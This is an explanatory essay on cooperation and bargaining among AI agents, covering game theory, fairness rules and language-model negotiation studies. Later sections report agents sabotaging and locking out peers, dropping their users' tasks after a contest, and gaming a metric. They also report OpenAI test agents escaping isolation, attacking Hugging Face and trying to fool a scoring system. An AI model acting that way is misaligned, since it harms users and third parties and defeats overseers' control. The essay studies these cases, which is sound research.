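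*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works better for competition than for cooperation. In its example of a competitive game, an agent chooses a move that it expects to earn 3, and it gets 7 if the human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent plans for a payoff of 8 because it expects its partner to choose the best move, but they get only 1 if the human makes a mistake.

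They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve soup. In a kitchen with two pots, agents trained by self-play used only the top one. They would wait for a person to take soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

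Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with a simple model that imitated human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the two types trained without human data in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

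The card game Hanabi is a clearer example of the problem. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited number of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in order. The maximum score is 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that learn to hint "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left". This works well between copies of the same agent, but an unfamiliar partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

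Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent such private codes. Suppose two strangers have to pick the same lever out of ten to get a reward. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play can settle on any of the nine, so two that trained separately will match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers differently for each partner during training, so the agents learn to pick the tenth and get 0.9. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, which are interchangeable, so a code that gives "blue" a special meaning stops working.

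Other-play did not solve the problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, but 17.36 when the three players came from separate training runs. When the teams also included a bot that imitated human players, they scored 12.18. The paper's method starts with an agent that uses no conventions, then adds them one level at a time, much like level-k reasoning. Agents trained this way lost fewer points with unfamiliar partners, and at every level they scored higher with the imitation bot than other-play agents did.

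Newer methods need less help from designers or train agents in more varied settings. Other-play requires someone to identify which parts of a game are interchangeable. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents instead learn which changes to a good strategy leave its expected score the same. Using these changes in training improved play between agents that had not trained together. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many kitchens so that it would have to learn more general habits. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trained an agent on 6,000 generated kitchens and tested it in five new ones with a simulated human partner.

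In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined varied kitchens with varied partners to train an agent for the cooking game Overcooked. The agent did better than those trained by earlier methods, both with unfamiliar agents and with simulated humans. The researchers also had 73 people play with agents trained by each of six methods, and they report that the new method coordinated best with people. Agents are therefore getting better at working with strangers, at least in games with a fixed score, but a team of language-model agents often has to decide for itself what counts as finished.

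### Teams of language models

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic compared tasks that agents could do mostly on their own with tasks where they depended on each other. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings counted. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But the team could search more widely, and about half of its findings came from code outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Inside those assigned areas, the team and the independent agents found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

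In a task that required more coordination, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. It measured how many of the agents' proposed changes became part of the main program, and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score was based on the fraction of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more of the code. For example, an agent that wrote 80 lines of one 100-line file and 20 lines of another would score 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

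| Model | Proposed changes | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few merged, especially in large teams | Worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most merged | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | More than the other newer models |

A team of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and a team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both teams left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. This is a sensible way to divide work, but it reduces the need for coordination more than it shows an ability to coordinate. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

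Every team produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic says models currently have poor taste in games, and the lack of a clear test of success may also have contributed. The agents looking for vulnerabilities had an arbiter to decide what counted. The game builders could see whether a change had been merged, but they had no way to tell whether anyone would enjoy the game.

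Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents share the facts a group needs. In a "hidden profile" task, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts, and together these show that the other option is better. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

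If all four agents had voted at random, the right option would have won a majority 31% of the time, counting ties as failures. Most of the models therefore did about as badly as chance, or worse. Human groups have the same weakness, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. An agent may fail to mention its private facts, or the others may ignore those facts once the group seems to agree. Anthropic's figures don't show how often each happened.

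The joint persistent goal doesn't fully cover this problem. It requires agents to tell each other when a goal is met, impossible or pointless, but not to share a private fact about a job candidate. SharedPlans covers this case, because an agent that intends the group to succeed has a reason to share whatever the group needs. STEAM has a similar feature that lets programmers specify what information one task needs from another. For example, when the scouts report that they have finished, they also report where the enemy is.

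The household tasks in EnactToM provide more direct evidence about the duty to tell a partner. A developer can meet the first two conditions of a joint persistent goal fairly easily by giving every agent the same unfinished goal and telling them all that they share it. The third depends on what the agents do when they learn something new. In 8 of the 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, an agent completed a physical action but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. In one of these, an agent opened a fridge, and the agents who depended on this never learned that it was open.

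In another 7 cases, an agent passed on an important fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. One agent revealed which cabinet to use after its partners had put the object on a different one. In 4 cases, agents wasted scarce messages. The only agent that knew which table to use wrote first to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. Other agents asked teammates to work in rooms those teammates couldn't enter, which suggests that the agents hadn't checked whether their partners could carry out the plan. These are all failed runs, so they show what goes wrong but not how often agents neglect these duties in general.

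### What happens when the goal changes?

The older theories deal with some kinds of change. If a plan stops working, Grosz and Kraus allow it to become partial again while the group looks for another way to reach the same goal. If the reason for the goal disappears, the agent that finds out has to tell the others before the team can disband. But a new goal requires a new commitment. In Smith and Cohen's account, one agent has to request it and the others have to confirm, and any of them can refuse.

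Language-model agents can sometimes agree on a new goal without being told how. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents were told to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. In several runs with Mythos 5, they agreed to hold a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers accepted the result and gave up their original tasks. This let them work towards one outcome, but the losing agents' users had no part in the decision. If an agent and its user also count as a team, the agent can't drop the user's goal for a new agreement with other agents without first telling the user that it can no longer do what they asked.

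## How do agents bargain when they want different things?

An agent may refuse a new shared goal because another goal would suit it better. The agents then have a bargaining problem, like two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In game theory, the disagreement point is what each agent gets if bargaining fails.

Suppose agents A and B have to divide ten hours of computing time. If they don't agree, neither gets any, so the disagreement point is 0 for both. A has plenty of work and values every hour at 1. B has a single job that takes four hours, so it values each of its first four hours at 1 and any further hours at 0. Giving B more than four hours would waste time that A could use, so the efficient agreements give A between six and ten hours and B the rest. Within that range, one agent can get more time only by taking it from the other.

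### Two definitions of a fair split

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is a party's payoff from the agreement and *d* is its payoff at the disagreement point. If A gets six hours and B gets four, the product is 24. Moving an hour to A gives 7 × 3 = 21, and moving an hour to B gives 5 × 4 = 20, because B can't use a fifth hour. The Nash solution is therefore six hours for A and four for B.

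In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its best possible outcome. The best possible outcome is 10 for A and 4 for B. If A gets *h* hours, then *h*/10 = (10 − *h*)/4, so A gets about 7.14 hours and B about 2.86, or 71% of the best outcome for each.

There is a case for each rule. Under Nash's, B gets everything it wants while A gives up 40% of its best outcome, which may seem unfair to A. But if B could use six hours instead of four, Nash's rule would give each agent five hours, just as it would if B could use all ten. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give B only 3.75 hours because of its six-hour limit, even though B would not reach that limit in an even split.

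*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with two others. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and here it also gives A six hours and B four. The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain, so its result depends on how A's payoffs compare with B's. B gets its four hours if an hour is worth slightly more to B than to A, but A gets all ten if it is worth slightly less.

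### When both sides are being fair

A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and B does better under Nash's. If each demands its share under the rule it prefers, they ask for 7.14 + 4 = 11.14 hours and get no deal. Either rule would have given A at least 6 hours and B at least 2.86.

Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement. It can happen when two companies train negotiating agents separately, each with its own rule for what counts as a fair outcome. Neither agent has to be greedy, because both rules are impartial, meaning that they would treat the two agents the same way if the agents swapped places.

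This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues studied it with an uneven version of the choice between Bach and Stravinsky. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Three reasonable rules lead to three different choices. Bach has the highest total, Stravinsky is best for the player who gets less, and tossing a coin between them, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average, has the highest Nash product (here, the two payoffs multiplied together).

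Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA learners from separate training runs. The learners cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but some pairs failed to coordinate in the repeated concert game because different runs had settled on different outcomes. The researchers also tested agents that followed a chosen fairness rule and punished partners for defecting. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, these agents mistook a partner's use of a different fairness rule for cheating and punished it.

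One remedy was to give each agent a set of acceptable rules. If the partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes the partner only when a different rule can't explain the partner's behaviour. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

Another agent can exploit this flexibility. If A accepts either rule and B accepts only Nash's, they will always end up with Nash's, and B will get its four hours. Each agent therefore has a reason to accept fewer rules, but if both do this, they may have none in common. The agents in the experiments also knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often don't.

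### Private information, threats and commitments

If A doesn't know how much work B has, B can claim it could use all ten hours. Both rules would then give each agent five. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the lie raises B's useful time from 2.86 hours to 4, and B wastes the fifth hour. If A expects such lies, it may reject an honest claim.

Private information can prevent a deal even when nobody lies. Suppose A is selling a spare hour that is worth nothing to A. The hour is worth either $10 or $4 to B, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A can make only one offer, asking for $10 earns it $5 on average and asking for $4 earns it $4. So A asks for $10, and half the time B refuses, though any price between $0 and $4 would have benefited both.

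Private information can delay agreement without preventing it. If A can lower its price after a refusal, they may still agree, but B then has a reason to hold out even when it values the hour at $10. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply-chain bargaining, compares language models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both.

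Threats work by changing the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. If A could get four hours elsewhere without a deal, Nash's rule would give A seven of the ten hours and B three. A could get the same split by threatening to disrupt B's other work, so that B would lose four hours if they reached no deal. This threat creates nothing of value, and A would gain nothing by carrying it out, so B may not believe it.

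A can make its demands more believable by binding itself in advance. If A can't accept less than nine hours, B has to choose between one hour and none. The ability to make commitments helped both players in the prisoner's dilemma, but in bargaining it can also reward whoever commits first. If both agents simultaneously commit to demanding nine hours, neither gets any.

The dispute over fairness can become the same kind of contest. If each agent can insist on its preferred rule or yield to the other's, the payoffs, A's first, are these:

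| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0, 0 | 7.14, 2.86 |
| A yields | 6, 4 | 6, 2.86 |

Each agent does better by insisting if the other yields, and by yielding if the other insists. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A mediator could suggest tossing a coin to decide which agent yields. But an agent that expects the other to yield anyway would lose by accepting. An agent that doesn't expect this still has a reason to say it does, because it might get a better offer.

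In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, in which the parties agree to replace their game with another that has the same structure. Every outcome in the new game is at least as good for both of them as the matching outcome in the old one, so they can agree to the switch without agreeing on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, but player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, but conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6.

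The players make a binding agreement to let a symbolic game decide what they do. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. If at least one wrote "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over part of the 8. If both wrote "dare", a random draw decides whether they both dare for real, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

| What they choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
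|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off. Some risk of a crash has to remain, because without it each player would have less reason to swerve.

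This only works if the players treat games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. Language models may not meet it, since Perrault and Wilder found that different framing can change a model's choices considerably. The players also have to avoid options that are always worse for them and be able to make binding agreements.

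The game also needs room for improvement. Without the option to concede, every outcome of this game except the crash already gives the players a total of 6, the most they can get, so payments between them can't produce a safe Pareto improvement. A and B have the same problem, because whenever exactly one of them yields, they already use all ten hours. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outside party can overcome this limit in almost any game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.

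*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, in which each party submits a program that carries out its plan but switches to an outcome better for both if the plans clash. For example, A's and B's programs could give each agent two hours instead of none if both insist. But making a clash less harmful makes insisting more tempting. Without this arrangement, B does better by insisting only if it thinks A is less than 29% likely to insist, and the arrangement raises that threshold to 57%. The agents could therefore clash more often, which is why safe Pareto improvements that preserve the original incentives are attractive.

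### How current agents bargain

In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. It combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues argue that Diplomacy depends more on planning than on coordination, so they designed a simpler game to study how agents negotiate.

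In their game, four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of the map's regions. They can negotiate privately and send troops to help each other, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. The researchers ran over 1,100 games with 16,000 negotiations. In 82 games, a person played against three language-model agents. The researchers then had agents play from the same starting positions. The table compares the human players with a mix of six models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six.

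| | Humans | Six-model mix | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5%* | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

*The paper's introduction gives 73.5%.

People made fewer deals than the mix of models but won almost twice as often. They also promised to send troops in far fewer of their deals. Gemini agreed to almost everything and won about as often as people did, so hard bargaining was not the only way to win. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as less reliable partners, but only the gap between people and Gemini was statistically significant.

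When the researchers told agents to negotiate more aggressively, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and they still closed about 95% of their negotiations. Agents told to deceive when necessary won 32.7% of games. Without any negotiation, the win rate was 12.3%. All the agents played against other language models, and people might have been less willing to accept their terms.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent interviewed the employee it represented, then bought and sold on a Slack channel without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

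Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people chose at random, a split at least that favourable to Opus would happen about one time in six.

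Asking for an aggressive agent made no significant difference to prices or sales in Project Deal, although aggressive instructions had helped in *Cooperate to Compete*. This may be because O'Neill and colleagues' game has one winner, while the employees in Project Deal were trading household items with coworkers. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that warmer agents generally did better. Aggressive agents sometimes got good terms, but they were more likely to end up with no deal.

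In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models. The announcement didn't name the models or say which did best, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026).

### More deals or a larger share?

Understanding the other side could help an agent find deals that benefit both, or help it take more for itself. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiation as using theory of mind to "create and claim economic value".

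Current agents reach deals so often that better understanding could add few more. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models that bought goods from simulated suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. The models differed more in how much of the available gain they kept, from 60% for Kimi K2.6 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures leave out the 10.9% of negotiations that a model started and never returned to, so models may have missed some deals by not following up.

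A high rate of agreement can also be a sign that agents are accepting bad deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user wanted to spend $500. If the user would rather have gone without the phone, the deal was worse than the disagreement point.

Some agents gain more by taking a higher risk of rejection. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models and with statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents gained the most overall, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive offers. Neither this result nor the comparison of Opus with Haiku isolates the effect of understanding the other side, because the agents also differed in other ways.

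In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing only what the agents knew. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same Qwen model, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The table shows average scores, where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal.

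| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In its written reasoning, the seller often identified what the buyer wanted, but it tended to offer this without asking for enough in return. The final price depended more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Telling agents to pair each concession with a demand didn't make the deals more efficient.

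The small error margins suggest that these scores leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as 0, the combined score is about 0.95 when neither side is informed, 0.87 when only the seller is, and 0.99 when both are. Knowing each other's priorities therefore seems to have created slightly more value but not more deals. The evidence that informing only the seller prevents deals is weak, because each condition had just 100 negotiations. In a second experiment, the same uninformed setup failed only 5% of the time.

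An agent also needs to understand the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a short chat about what they liked to read. The study found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users' tastes. When the agents ranked ten books, they agreed with their users on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

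## Do language-model agents recognise each other when their tasks conflict?

The agents that traded belongings or haggled over a car knew from the start that they were dealing with someone else. An agent working on a shared computer may not be told that another agent is using it too. It may notice only that its changes keep disappearing, and it has to work out that another agent is responsible and what that agent wants before it can negotiate.

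Anthropic argues that today's agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a prompt and return a result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear rank. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which each agent had two such peers but didn't know about them.

### Three agents and one program

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine, which all three could reach, held a Python program. One copy had instructions to convert it to Rust, another to TypeScript and the third to Go. Anthropic had seen similar clashes in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

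Each of the three agents had an instruction it could carry out only if the other two failed, though none started with a hostile goal. Every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others', for example by locking rivals out, shutting down their programs and passing off code as someone else's.

Inverse planning shows why this mistake is easy to make. A saboteur would overwrite the Rust version, but so would an agent with orders to deliver a TypeScript one. An agent that never considers the second explanation can't reach it. Suppose the Rust agent thinks the two explanations equally likely, and expects its work to disappear with probability 0.9 under either. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage stays at one half however often the work disappears. Asking the other agent would tell it more. If a colleague would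 explain itself with probability 0.8 and a saboteur with probability 0.2, an explanation lowers the probability of sabotage to 0.2. Retaliating makes things worse, because the other agents then have real sabotage to observe.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest were unsettled after four hours. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or were unsettled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left each other written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

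Anthropic reports, however, that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In some runs that count as truces, one agent shut out the others and later let them back in. The 98% therefore covers only how the conflicts ended and leaves out any damage the agents did first. A more capable model may be better at seeing why it should stop, but it is also faster at taking control of a machine. Recognising the others as colleagues did not rule out force for one agent running on Mythos Preview. It considered cutting off their access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against the prospect of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

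A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. When Mythos 5 agents held a contest to choose a programming language, the losers gave up their tasks. The agents first had to agree on what to measure, which is the same difficulty as agreeing on a fairness rule. The Rust agent, which expected to win on performance, described its proposal in its reasoning as self-serving but principled, and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". It went on to win the contest. Asking a human would have taken longer but would have left the choice to the people whose instructions clashed.

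Stronger models have come out since this experiment. Perrault and Wilder found that a newer Claude model, Fable 5.1, was generous to nearly every other model when it divided credits between them. But dividing credits is an easier test, because neither model had a task that the other made impossible.

### Unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar settings

Anthropic's agents were dealing with copies of themselves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested cooperation with strangers instead. In Concordia, a text simulation, agents write what they want to do, and a game master, itself run by a language model, decides what happens. The contest took place in late 2024, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All of the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters,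 and the teams wrote only the code around it, so richer teams could not win by using a better model.

There were five kinds of scenario. Friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams practised on public versions. For the final test, the organisers changed the time, the place and the number of players, and added partners the teams had never seen.

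The scenarios also varied who was in the majority. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the team's agent and a few were strangers. This tested whether the agents' way of cooperating still worked when they met others, including some who did not cooperate. In "visitor" scenarios, a single agent joined a group of strangers and had to fit in with how they did things.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). Only five did significantly better than a standard comparison agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest measured cooperation. But there were only 14 final scenarios, and many called for several of these skills at once, so it is hard to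 separate each skill's effect from whatever else made a scenario difficult.

The few agents that did well across very different scenarios tended to be persuasive, adaptable and good at following norms. The best agents outperformed the comparison agent mainly in persuasion, while the worst were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes strayed from its goal or wrote irrelevant text, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

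### Rules that make cooperation pay

Agents may not need to understand a stranger if the rules make cooperation the best choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules using six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Without these rules, all except the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

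The first remedy was repetition, in which the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. With mediation, players could let a mediator act for them under a rule that everyone knew in advance. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

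In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then better whatever your partner does. If your partner cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two transfers cancel out.

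A mediator can achieve something similar. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

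| Rule | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rule can sustain full cooperation between rational players, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. The large differences therefore come from how the models handled the rules, possibly because some rules require players to infer more about each other. Players with a good contract don't need to predict their partners, while players relying on reputation have to judge a stranger from a short record, in which a defection might be greed or a fair punishment for someone else's greed.

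The models' behaviour fits this account. In the reputation games, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. But they may also have had trouble with long histories of any kind, since they cooperated more in these games when shown fewer past rounds.

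The simulation behind the near-perfect figures in the last column replaced models that did badly, such as GPT-4o, with models that did well, without teaching any model to cooperate. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments. Nobody enforced the result of the contest between Anthropic's agents, but the losers conceded even though they could have started fighting again.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

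The models in CoopEval cooperated mainly because it benefited them. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went further and risked their own tasks to help others. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how they worked together.

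Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the scoring system. Some of their experiments could crash an agent or require it to end its run, so they needed volunteers. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little computing budget left.

One agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A second agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it for two hours. A third told the second that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The second agent appears to have decided to go ahead, partly out of fairness, though METR is not certain that it did. In another case, an agent volunteered to try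 to force its system to reset, and its record ends right after the attempt.

The agent that had invented one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work. It estimated that the attempt would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance or more of ruining its task. Even so, METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without doing their share.

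The sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for others than they appear, because many of the agents thought the scoring system would disqualify them for having seen the answer in a forbidden way. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of success, and that giving this up would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.02 expected successes and the others would gain 3 in total. Albarracin and colleagues' experiments use a weight λ that runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. With this weighting, the agent should volunteer if λ is above about 0.007. If it thought it had a 50% chance, λ would have to be above 0.14.

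Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make the models give in to pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which contains many examples of self-sacrifice. And some developers train agents in groups and reward them for a shared result. The repeated urging in METR's cases fits the first explanation. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which gives the third some support, but METR did not investigate this. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model, so agents running on other models might behave differently. METR also had to use AI tools to read most of the records, and it describes these tools as often unreliable.

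These agents expressed delight at finding each other and soon began calling each other peers. Their goals were compatible, since a trick one agent used to fool the scoring system could help them all. The agents converting the Python program had no shared interest of this kind and took each other for enemies.

### Can't they model each other, or don't they?

Anthropic thinks its models know enough about others but aren't disposed to use that knowledge unprompted. This view is about how the models judge sources of information and apparent agreement in a group, as in its tests with lying scouts and hidden facts. In discussing the three-way conflict, Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as having a "recurring inability to consider the goals of others". An inability is a different problem, because a reminder would not fix it.

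Some research suggests that models lack the ability. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was told what other people believed and still usually chose the wrong action. GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, but *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found a similar problem in 16 models that process both images and text. Telling these models how many steps deep to reason about others did not reliably change what they did. Most failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and when the signals were there, their partners failed to act on them.

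*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews studies in which models such as GPT-4 answered basic questions about beliefs almost perfectly, but often failed to use the answers when making decisions. Coding agents, for example, rarely asked for clarification when their instructions were vague. People often fail in the same way, according to the paper.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures how much more accurate a model is, in percentage points, on questions about what someone believes, feels or intends than on questions that require using that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. A large gap doesn't prove that the model could have done better with a reminder. The second kind of question also requires common sense and knowledge of cause and effect, so a model may know what someone believes without being able to work out what that person will do.

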